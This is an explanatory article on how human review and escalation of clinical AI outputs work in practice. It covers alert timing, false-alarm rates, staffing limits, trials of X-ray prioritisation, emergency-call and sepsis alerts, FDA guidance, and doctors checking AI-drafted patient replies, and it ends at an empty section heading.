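# Escalation and Human Review in Healthcare AI: Time, Staffing and Privacy

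## What a human check on clinical AI is and what it needs to work

Hospitals, general practices, insurers and care services use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients are getting worse, sort scans and requests, draft messages and watch people at risk. The usual safeguard is a *human check*, or review, in which a person examines an AI output and can accept, change or stop it. Escalation moves a case to somebody else when the first person cannot deal with it or does not respond. Both matter more as the tools spread. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that 81% of doctors in a March 2026 American Medical Association (AMA) survey said they used AI in their work, twice as many as in 2023.

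### One patient and one alert

The following case and its times are invented. A 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two nights after a bowel operation, and an infection is starting. By 01:00 her breathing has quickened enough for a careful observer to notice. At 02:00 a nurse measures her pulse, breathing, temperature and blood pressure and enters them in the record. Software combines these measurements with her blood results and produces a risk score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital has set the *threshold*, the lowest score that triggers an alert, at 0.60, so the system sends an alert to the nurse's phone. An *alert* is a message from an AI system that prompts a person to look at a particular patient or case.

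Without treatment, the woman's blood pressure will collapse at 06:00. The *lead time* is how long before the harmful event the AI raises its alert, which here is four hours. The *time window* is the period after a problem becomes detectable in which action can still change the outcome. If antibiotics and fluids have to start by 04:00 to prevent the collapse, the window runs from 01:00 to 04:00. A third of it has passed when the AI raises its alert at 02:00, which leaves two hours to start treatment.

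The nurse is busy with another patient and doesn't read the message until 02:25. She goes to the bed, repeats the measurements and looks at the wound. She can now decide that the score is misleading, keep watching, or call for help. She calls the doctor on duty at 02:35. The ward has an *escalation path*, a fixed order in which staff call people about a case, with a time limit for each to answer. The doctor has fifteen minutes, but is in the emergency department and does not pick up. At 02:50 the call reaches its *timeout*, the point at which an unanswered alert passes to the next person. It goes to the *rapid response team*, hospital staff with critical care training who come to patients deteriorating outside intensive care. The team examines the patient at 03:05 and starts antibiotics at 03:35, with 25 minutes to spare.

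Without the timeout, the doctor returns the call at 04:10, agrees with the nurse and orders the same drugs. The treatment starts too late, even though the score was right, the nurse checked it properly, and the record shows that two professionals reviewed the case. Somebody had also shaped the outcome long before that night by choosing 0.60 as the threshold. At 0.75, the nurse would have received no alert at 02:00.

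### The systems that depend on a check

Deterioration scores alert staff to go to a patient's bedside. Image-sorting software moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list or marks a region for a second look. Similar software sorts referrals and patients' messages, where the main danger is that an urgent request is placed near the bottom and goes unopened for days. Other tools draft text for clinicians, who check a note or reply by reading it before signing or sending it. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) lists drafting clinical notes among the uses of large generative models, and inaccuracies and errors among the risks.

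Patients see the output of conversational systems first, and another person may see it only if something triggers a handover. Half the countries in WHO's European region have introduced chatbots for patients, according to Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to clarify liability for AI in healthcare*. Monitors at home and on wards use sensors, wearables or cameras. ITU (2022), in its edition of earlier WHO guidance, describes systems that use sensor data to offer a patient a specific intervention and notify a health-care provider of any emerging concern. Insurers use AI in deciding whether to pay for a treatment. Several US state bills would require a human to review denials, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop*.

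Regulation of these tools is uneven. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) note that hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores locally and without regulation, while regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device. The generative AI used in primary care, they add, is often a general-purpose product that no health regulator oversees. When no regulator has examined a tool, hospitals and clinics have to rely more on their own checks.

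### What the reviewer sees in 1,000 patients

Two easily confused numbers describe how well a system flags patients. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the problem whom the system flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the problem. A developer can truthfully report high sensitivity even when nearly all the alerts a nurse answers are false.

The table shows how, using illustrative figures. In both columns, the system flags 80% of patients who have the problem and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. The columns differ only in how common the problem is.

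| Per 1,000 patients | Problem affects 10% | Problem affects 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the problem | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 8 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| All alerts | 170 | 107 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7% |

Almost half of the alerts are real for the common problem, but only about one in thirteen is real for the rare one. The software and threshold are the same, but 990 healthy patients generate far more false alarms than ten sick patients can generate true ones. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the share of unaffected patients whom the system flags, and *p* the share of all patients who have the problem, the positive predictive value is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). As *p* shrinks, a larger share of alerts are false. A hospital that buys a score because of its results in intensive care, then uses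 it on general wards where collapse is much rarer, should expect results like those in the right-hand column.

Reviewing the 107 alerts at ten minutes each also takes nearly eighteen hours of staff time and finds eight patients. *Review capacity* is the number of cases the available staff can examine properly in a given period, and *overload* is a period in which cases arrive faster than staff can review them. People also learn to stop looking at alerts after long runs of false alarms, which is called alert fatigue.

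### Four conditions for a check that can change something

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician also needs knowledge of the AI system, enough time to examine its output, the authority to dispute it, and the ability to intervene in practice.

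The nurse on the surgical ward needs to know which measurements go into the score, that it includes nothing about how the wound looks, and which patients it tends to get wrong. The nurse does not need to know the mathematics. The developer has to supply much of this information. AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, asks in its *Proposed Policy Positions* for disclosure of the training data, a clear account of intended use and limits, and labelling modelled on a drug's indications and contraindications.

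The condition that was not met in the second version of the case was time, which here means more than free minutes. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) cites the same commentary and calls the condition "cognitive space", which a nurse with ten free minutes does not have if two other phones are ringing.

Authority means being allowed to act, for example when a nurse may call the rapid response team despite a doctor's disagreement, or a reviewer at an insurer may overturn a denial without a manager's signature. The ability to intervene depends more on physical resources and available people, such as a free bed, the drug in stock, or someone who can drive to the house where a sensor has registered a fall. A useful test from *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* is whether the clinician can proceed safely when the system is unavailable.

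Strength in one of the four conditions does not make up for the lack of another. An expert with full authority but no time lets the output through, and so does a trainee who has an hour but no authority to object. A hospital can address this by putting the review arrangement in writing. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what to specify: who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to override or reverse a decision, and how the reviewer documents the result. The four conditions rest on argument rather than a trial, so they are more useful for identifying how a check can fail than for guaranteeing that it will succeed.

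### The dispute over relying on clinicians

Official bodies rely heavily on clinicians to check clinical AI. UN News reported in *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) that WHO put human autonomy first among its principles for health AI because people must remain in control of medical decisions. Pujari's *External facing*, a January 2026 entry in WHO's AI portal, classes sole reliance on AI for clinical decisions as "Not Allowed" and tells users to cross-check outputs. The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

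*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes review one of four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. The software's purpose must include letting a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it. This criterion applies to the product and imposes no general duty on doctors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the FDA's position more broadly, listing it as another body that recommends clinicians approve outputs before anyone acts on them. The FDA also doubts that independent review is always possible, and the National Law Review notes that the agency will consider how time-critical the decision is and how automated the software is. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a tool that predicts cardiovascular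 events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless the tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the shorter timescale on which deterioration scores work.

One reason to have a person check clinical AI is that software can fail in ways its developer never saw. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts an example from W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. An algorithm detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A clinician can also ask what the patient wants, which may not be in the data. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. The AMA's chief executive,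 John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today", which leaves open whether they will have to be in the future.

Price uses the pneumonia case to show that medical AI needs oversight, but he disagrees with policymakers about who should provide it. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that policymakers leave a large share of governance to the individual provider, and that a growing body of research shows providers are poorly prepared for it. Clinicians often fail to spot flawed or biased models, even with explanatory tools. They are short of time, many trained before such systems existed, and they tend to defer to a machine that is usually right (automation bias). Often no suitable clinician is available. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gives the example of a tool that does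 an ophthalmologist's work but is useless in a district without an ophthalmologist, because one has to double-check each answer.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues give an example of how incentives can discourage doctors from overriding AI. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag may mean an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, the doctor has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and carry the liability if the software proves right. The doctor is formally free to disagree, but doing so brings more work and legal risk. Tom Lawton and colleagues describe how clinicians can end up checking that the machine's output makes sense, or just passing it on, instead of doing what they do best. More time would not fix another limit of human review, which is that reviewers see one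 case at a time. A model that underestimates risk in one group of patients may look reasonable in every single case. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that oversight built around a single neutral reviewer tends to miss harms that arise where several disadvantages combine.

The JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and others, raises a more radical objection: once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, human correction makes the results worse. Khosla and his son Neal, also an author, have a financial interest in the outcome, since Vinod invests in AI and Neal runs a virtual primary care company.

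The argument holds up under simple arithmetic, whatever the interests of those making it. Review helps only when it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer removes 50 and adds 18, leaving 68. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 cases, the rate Emanuel uses in his interview with Southwick, the same reviewer removes half an error on average and adds about 20.

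But the calculation treats all errors as equally bad, even though missing a cancer is worse than repeating a test needlessly. It also assumes that the reviewer and the AI work from the same information, whereas the nurse on the surgical ward learns more by going to see the patient. When twelve of thirteen alerts are false, nobody proposes treating every flagged patient unseen, and the main purpose of the alert is to prompt that visit. The JAMA argument is stronger for diagnosis or guideline-based prescribing, where the doctor rereads what the AI has already read.

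### Which parts evidence could settle

The studies so far suggest, but do not establish, that doctors add more errors than they remove. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that AI alone can beat doctors who use the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such tasks do not capture the breadth of clinical practice. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected to the JAMA essay on the same ground. Emanuel concedes that only a few of the studies took place in real care, and that nobody has a good figure for how often doctors misdiagnose patients on their own, which is the baseline any comparison needs.

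A hospital could fill these gaps by comparing clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together on one task, counting the errors that reviewers catch and introduce, and testing whether protected time or training changes that balance. It could also test Price's longer-term alternative, in which developers evaluate AI with minimal clinician oversight and experts then audit random samples of its work. The results will probably differ between a thyroid scan and a drafted reply, and they will change as models improve, so a result from 2024 is weak evidence about a system bought in 2026.

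Empirical research cannot settle other parts of the dispute, such as whether a patient is entitled to a human decision that is slightly less accurate, or who should answer for a harmful decision. Only 8% of the countries in WHO's European survey have liability standards for health AI, according to Global Government Forum. Yu argues that patients should be able to contest an AI-mediated recommendation and obtain human review. This is a claim about rights, so it would hold even if human review were less accurate.

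In practice, the two main camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. AMIA wants clinicians to stay involved and to have more say where the potential harm is greater, but it calls "clinician checks output" insufficient without institutional monitoring and accountability. Price expects humans to remain in the loop for a long time in many settings, and asks hospitals to tell them exactly what their job is. Explaining a result kindly to a patient and verifying it are different jobs that need different amounts of time, training and information.

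## Working out how much time the reviewer has

The time a reviewer has for a case is the part of the time window that the other steps don't use. Staff have to take a measurement and record it, software has to score it, and a message has to reach the reviewer, who looks at the case, decides and often needs to find a colleague. Then someone has to give the treatment. To find out whether human review can work, a hospital adds up these delays and compares the total with the time window.

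### Adding up the delays

The invented case of the woman on the surgical ward shows the method. The table gives each delay in minutes, starting at 01:00, when her infection first became detectable. Both versions of the case include an assumed half hour for the drugs to start.

| Step | With the timeout | Without the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Data entry: a nurse measures and records vital signs | 60 | 60 |
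| Scoring and notice: the alert reaches the phone | 0 | 0 |
| First look: the nurse reads the alert | 25 | 25 |
| Decision: the nurse examines the patient and calls for help | 10 | 10 |
| Reaching someone who can order treatment | 30 | 95 |
| Treatment: antibiotics start | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 155 | 220 |
| Time window | 180 | 180 |

The time available for the review is the window minus every other delay. With the timeout, the other steps take 145 minutes, so the nurse has 35 minutes to decide and uses ten. Without it, the other steps take 210 minutes, so the antibiotics would have started half an hour too late even if the nurse had decided instantly.

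The largest delay in the first column comes before the software has any data. If a ward measures vital signs every four hours, a problem that begins at a random moment goes unmeasured for two hours on average, and sometimes for nearly four. A better algorithm can't shorten that delay. Software that recalculates its score once an hour adds another half hour on average. Records and phone systems usually hold the times of the later steps, but nobody records when a problem became detectable, so clinicians have to estimate it from past cases.

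Averages can make the arrangement look safer than it is. A ward with a typical total of 155 minutes has 25 minutes to spare, but if one alert in ten goes unread for an extra half hour, those patients are treated late. A better method is to add up each patient's delays and count how many patients were treated within the window. Adding the median of each step does not give the median total, because a busy night can slow several steps at once.

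A hospital whose total is too long can use AI to make some steps much faster, but the time saved is useful only if the next step can start sooner. In the version without the timeout, the doctor is busy until 04:10. If the nurse had read the alert immediately, she would have called at 02:10 instead of 02:35, but the doctor would still have called back at 04:10, so she would have spent the 25 minutes waiting. The same happens when the next step is a weekly meeting, a fixed clinic or a scanner with a waiting list. Waits of this kind grow steeply as a service nears full capacity.

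### Faster X-ray reports in the LungIMPACT trial

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, LungIMPACT, of whether a faster first look at chest X-rays leads to a faster diagnosis. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners had requested at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024. The AI product, qXR, analysed every X-ray, and the radiologist or radiographer writing the report could see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also sent an immediate notice to the worklist for each X-ray it classified as abnormal, so that staff could report that one first. The two groups differed only in when staff received the AI's findings.

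The researchers had reason to expect a benefit. England's lung cancer standard calls for a computed tomography (CT) scan, which shows far more than an X-ray, within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray and preferably on the same day. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), staff might ask patients on prioritised days to wait for a check and then send them for a CT scan before they went home.

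| Outcome | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from X-ray to report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scans on the same day | 84 | 88 |
| CT scans within 72 hours | 236 | 241 |
| Median time to CT, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to CT, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Median time to urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Median time to lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
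| Median time to start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reports came about 13 hours sooner, and that was the only clear difference. (The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because the researchers counted every later CT scan, including many that had nothing to do with the X-ray, while only 558 patients had a lung cancer diagnosis.)

The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis, which makes the result less surprising. Even if all 13 hours had carried through to diagnosis, patients would have been diagnosed about half a day earlier, and the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten days. Faster reporting could make a large difference only by changing what happened next, above all by getting patients to a scanner before they left. The table shows that same-day scans were rare in both groups.

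The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so this comparison alone cannot rule out a useful gain. The CT comparison provides stronger evidence because it covers 13,347 scans and its interval is narrower, from 7% shorter to 2% longer.

A hospital could have predicted the problem by listing the delays. Woznitza and colleagues note that in April 2025 the median wait in England was two days for an X-ray report but 15 days for a chest CT. In *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, a statement from University College London Hospitals, Woznitza, the principal investigator, said the delay lay in everything after the report: telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the meeting where specialists agree on a plan. Some reports were also slow. Even with prioritisation, a quarter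 of all X-rays, flagged or not, waited more than 93 hours for a report, which is longer than the 72 hours allowed for reaching a CT scan.

The researchers concluded that hospitals should not include worklist prioritisation when they install X-ray AI for this purpose. That conclusion holds for the pathway they tested, which they otherwise left unchanged so that they would measure the effect of the AI notice and not of a reorganised service. The trial compared early AI notices with later ones, so it does not show whether using the AI is better than not using it at all.

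*Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, an earlier trial in which radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients straight to a same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, which suggests that changing the pathway could speed up diagnosis. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With immediate reporting, staff could act while the patient was still in the building, which isn't possible when the report arrives after 34 hours.

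The LungIMPACT team now recommends that an AI flag should prompt an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a prepared set of further tests. Nobody has tested that combination in a randomised trial. Two smaller before-and-after evaluations of X-ray AI found shorter waits. In one, at a Scottish site, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the pathway. Those additions may explain the whole improvement.

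Patients also waited longer for a diagnosis when the AI marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report did not. This happened in 53 of the 558 cancers, and the median wait was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. That gap of 68 days is more than 120 times the 13 hours that prioritisation saved. These cancers may have been harder to see, and the researchers know of only a few definite errors, so the reporters were not necessarily careless. The comparison was also exploratory and added after the trial. Still, it gives a hospital reason to consider having reviewers take a second look at disagreements before it pays for faster first reports.

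### Alerts during emergency calls

When somebody's heart stops, treatment has to start within a few minutes, and the first effective treatment is often a bystander pressing on the patient's chest. The dispatcher who answers the emergency call has to recognise the cardiac arrest and then tell the caller what to do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI could speed this up in Copenhagen. From September 2018 to the end of 2019, software analysed the words spoken in each call and estimated every second how likely a cardiac arrest was. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system showed the dispatcher an alert in a random half of the calls and recorded the alert without displaying it in the other half.

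The researchers analysed 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with visible alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be chance. They weren't faster either. These are the average times from the start of the call:

| Event | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspects cardiac arrest | 80 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Dispatcher recognises it | 102 seconds | 103 seconds |
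| Dispatcher starts instructions for chest compressions | 149 seconds | 151 seconds |

Unlike the X-ray report, this alert came when somebody could act on it. The dispatcher was already on the line with the caller and could have begun the instructions at once. But the alert came only about 20 seconds before the dispatcher's own judgement, and the dispatcher needed that time to decide whether to believe it.

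Dispatchers had good reason to hesitate, because 82% of alerts in the group that saw them were false. A dispatcher who obeyed every alert immediately would have sent an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle to more than four false alarms for every real cardiac arrest, but asking the caller another question first would have used up the time the alert gained. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert would have caught 22 more of the 318 arrests in that group and saved about 20 seconds on the rest. Across both groups, it would also have added 1,519 emergency dispatches, an increase of 2.7%.

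*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that the software gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts. Showing them which of the caller's words had raised the estimate might have shortened the check, but the Copenhagen team did not test that. Speech software has improved a lot since 2019, so the trial is a poor guide to the accuracy of such a system today. The trial's timings are still useful for planning. If an alert comes 20 seconds before the dispatcher would have recognised the emergency and takes 20 seconds to check, the patient gains nothing from it. The service then has to make the alert earlier, more trustworthy or quicker to check.

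### Sepsis alerts and the three-hour comparison

Clinicians usually have hours to act on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The best-known evidence on how quickly staff should answer an AI alert for sepsis comes from TREWS, a warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. A 2022 study at five hospitals compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert waited longer. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with early confirmation, after adjustment for differences between the patients, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

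Nobody assigned patients at random to an early or a late response, so this finding does not prove that answering within three hours saves lives. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an alert that may have waited because the care team was small or overwhelmed. An overwhelmed team may also give antibiotics late, miss other problems and have more deaths, with or without the alert. This is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the response time and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither causes the other. The patients may also differ, since a clinician can confirm an obvious case quickly but may hesitate over a patient with several illnesses, who is also more likely to die.

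The researchers adjusted for as many such factors as they could and described the result as an association. They could adjust only for what the record contains, and it is hard to tell from the record how stretched a team was on a particular night. Later writers have sometimes dropped this caution. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality. The three hours were a dividing line for the analysis, not the end of the time window, and a patient whose blood pressure is about to collapse may have much less time.

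A later trial in Thailand avoided the main weakness of the TREWS study by using randomisation. According to a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the AI alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, against about 60% with usual care. At three hours, the alert group led by about 5.5 percentage points. The trial took place in a single hospital, and giving antibiotics sooner does not necessarily save lives. But it is better evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can shorten the time from arrival to treatment, because an overstretched team was about equally likely to end up in either group. Only three of the 11 studies in the review examined what happened to care or patients, rather than just the accuracy of the alerts.

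Even an alert that comes before treatment saves no time if staff have already noticed the problem. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many health systems have used, reportedly identified 87% of high-risk cases. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that this figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood. An order for that test is itself a strong clue that the patient may have sepsis. A hospital estimating lead time should therefore count from the alert to the moment when staff would have acted anyway, and treat any later alert as giving no lead time.

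### When an alert comes too early

An earlier alert gives the reviewer more time, but it can come so early that there is little to review. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from ICUGuardian, a system that uses language models to reassess intensive care patients every hour and warn when a patient may need a major treatment, such as a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure. The team tested it on past patients' records, which they fed in hour by hour, hiding everything that came later.

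Three intensive care doctors then reviewed 46 alerts. For each, they saw two possible times for a warning, the time of the alert and the time when staff had started treatment, without knowing which was which. They judged the alert time appropriate in 82.6% of their assessments and gave it an average score of 3.70 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.49 they gave the start of treatment. The median alert came 4.84 hours before treatment.

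Earlier alerts scored lower. Alerts up to six hours ahead averaged 3.90, and those nine to twelve hours ahead averaged 3.53. Beyond twelve hours the average fell to 2.73, below the 3 that the doctors used for "acceptable", probably because a patient so far from needing treatment still looks fairly well, so the reviewer has nothing to confirm. The sensible response may be to measure again in an hour, and a hospital that wants very early alerts should plan staff time for those repeat visits. The twelve-hour limit is only a rough indication, because it is based on three doctors' scores for a handful of alerts that early.

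The doctors' approval also applies only to alerts for patients who did receive the treatment in question. In the whole evaluation, 128 of the system's 271 treatment alerts concerned patients with no record of receiving that treatment at any time in their stay. Some of those patients may have needed it, but the timing scores don't cover them. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a replay cannot include what staff noticed at the bedside but never wrote down, or show how acting earlier would have changed the patient's course.

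The median of 4.84 hours runs to when staff actually began treatment, which may have been later than ideal, so it is not the time a reviewer would have. A quarter of the alerts also came less than two and a half hours before treatment began. On the surgical ward, 95 minutes passed between the alert and the antibiotics, which would fit into two and a half hours but would leave less than an hour to deal with any problems.

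### How the FDA treats time-critical software

The FDA considers whether a clinician has time to check an AI's output when deciding if decision support software falls under its device rules. Two of the four criteria that keep software outside those rules bear on time. Criterion 3 requires the software to support a professional's decision, and Criterion 4 requires independent review.

In its September 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions met neither criterion. It reasoned that an urgent alarm directs a professional to act more than it informs a decision, and that the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons for it. Its examples of regulated devices included alerts for sepsis or stroke and software that monitors hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration.

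The FDA revised the text on 6 January 2026 and replaced it again on 29 January. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, calls the updates incremental, and the practical result for urgent alerts is much the same. The FDA no longer lists time-critical use among the general reasons for failing Criterion 3 and now discusses it mainly under Criterion 4. There it keeps the central statement that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time" for an independent review. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation, is still a device.

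The larger change concerns non-urgent software. In 2022 the agency treated any risk score for a specific disease as too specific to meet Criterion 3, whatever its time horizon, so the tool that predicts cardiovascular events would have been a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules when only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria. Whether it would enforce them for the cardiovascular tool now depends on whether the tool predicts events only within the next 24 hours.

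The agency expects time pressure to increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software, because people cannot weigh other information. But the Copenhagen dispatchers, who worked under extreme time pressure, made the opposite error and failed to act on some correct alerts. Both errors come from a lack of time to check, which forces a person to either trust an alert or ignore it. A long run of false alarms makes people more likely to ignore alerts.

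Software classified as a medical device faces regulatory scrutiny, which may include review before sale, but this does not give the nurse more time to review an alert. The FDA classifies software by its intended use, so a deterioration score has the same status on a ward where staff answer alerts in five minutes as on one where they take two hours.

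## Placing the review before, during or after the AI acts

Once a hospital knows how much time a reviewer has, it can choose among four main positions for the review. With *approval before sending*, nothing reaches the patient until a person accepts it, as when a doctor reads a drafted reply before sending it. With *advice during care*, a clinician sees the patient and makes the decisions while software comments on those decisions. With *delayed approval*, the AI finishes its part of a case, such as taking the patient's history, and a clinician later decides on diagnosis and treatment. With *sampling afterwards*, the AI acts alone and a person examines some of its decisions after they have taken effect.

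### Three questions for choosing a position

When staff should review an AI's action depends on whether they can undo it before it does harm, how much time they have, and how many cases there are.

| Can staff undo the act in time? | Does approval fit in the time window? | Can staff review every case? | Where to put the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Approval first, immediate or delayed |
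| No | Yes | No | Approval first, with the AI limited to fewer kinds of case |
| No | No | Either | The AI only advises, and the clinician on the spot decides |
| Yes | Either | Yes | The AI acts, and a person reviews every case soon afterwards |
| Yes | Either | No | Sampling, if an error that nobody notices would do little harm |

The last row has a condition because a reversible error stays in place until somebody finds it. A pharmacist can cancel a repeat prescription until the patient collects it, but if staff check only one prescription in ten, errors in the other nine go uncorrected. Sampling protects later patients by revealing a fault in the system but does little for those already affected, so it suits appointment reminders better than drug doses.

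The third row covers emergencies such as the cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen, where a second person would have had no time to approve anything and the software could only advise the dispatcher. A hospital can check whether there is time for approval by comparing the sum of delays from the previous section with the time available.

The number of cases is the easiest of the three to underestimate. Suppose a group of clinics receives 300 patient messages a day and a doctor needs two minutes to check each drafted reply against the record, which adds up to ten hours of work. If the doctors have two hours between them and approve all 300 drafts anyway, they spend 24 seconds on each. A doctor still formally approves every reply before it is sent, but has time to do little more than skim it.

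The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax state rules so that companies can test AI products, uses reversibility in a similar way. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to test a clinical use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### Approving drafted replies to patients

Many patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website connected to their medical record. Some portals now use AI to draft the reply, which the doctor can edit before sending. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors' edits removed errors from such drafts. The participants were 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly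 Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) failed to deal with it adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, the trade magazine Medical Economics reports.

Automation bias is a more likely explanation than lack of medical knowledge, since these doctors answer such messages in their daily work. This bias can stop doctors from looking for information that would contradict the draft. A doctor writing a reply from scratch has to look up the patient's drugs and test results, but one reviewing a draft only has to decide whether it looks right, and a fluent reply based on an old drug list does look right. Most of the drafts in the simulation were sound, so quick reading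 usually worked.

Automation bias can also make a reviewer overlook what the draft leaves out. Suppose a patient asks for a repeat prescription and mentions in the last line that one calf is swollen, which can be a sign of a blood clot. A draft that deals only with the prescription may contain no false sentences, so the doctor can catch the omission only by reading the patient's message as carefully as the draft.

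The simulation was small, involved no real patients and included no comparison with replies from doctors working unaided, who also make mistakes. Its drafts were also faulty more often than a good system's should be, but a lower error rate would not necessarily make reviewers more careful. If 2% of 1,000 drafts are faulty and doctors miss 70% of those, 14 faulty replies still reach patients under a doctor's name. Doctors may well miss a larger share when only one draft in 50 is faulty.

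*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. This offers some reassurance, but an edit does not prove that the doctor checked the facts. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a doctor replaced a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain with a 59-word reply. A doctor could shorten a reply like this without opening the patient's record.

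Careful checking also uses up much of the time that drafting is supposed to save. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in primary care, in which doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on a study of 146,000 portal conversations. A clinic that expects large time savings from drafted replies therefore pressures its doctors to skip the check.

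The first signs of failure appear in the portal's logs, when doctors approve long drafts within seconds or send clinical advice without opening the patient's record. Later signs include corrections sent to patients and patients who write again because the reply missed their question. A rising share of unedited drafts could mean that the drafts are better or that doctors are less careful. Testing doctors with drafts that contain planted errors can show which.

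### Advice during the consultation at Penda Health

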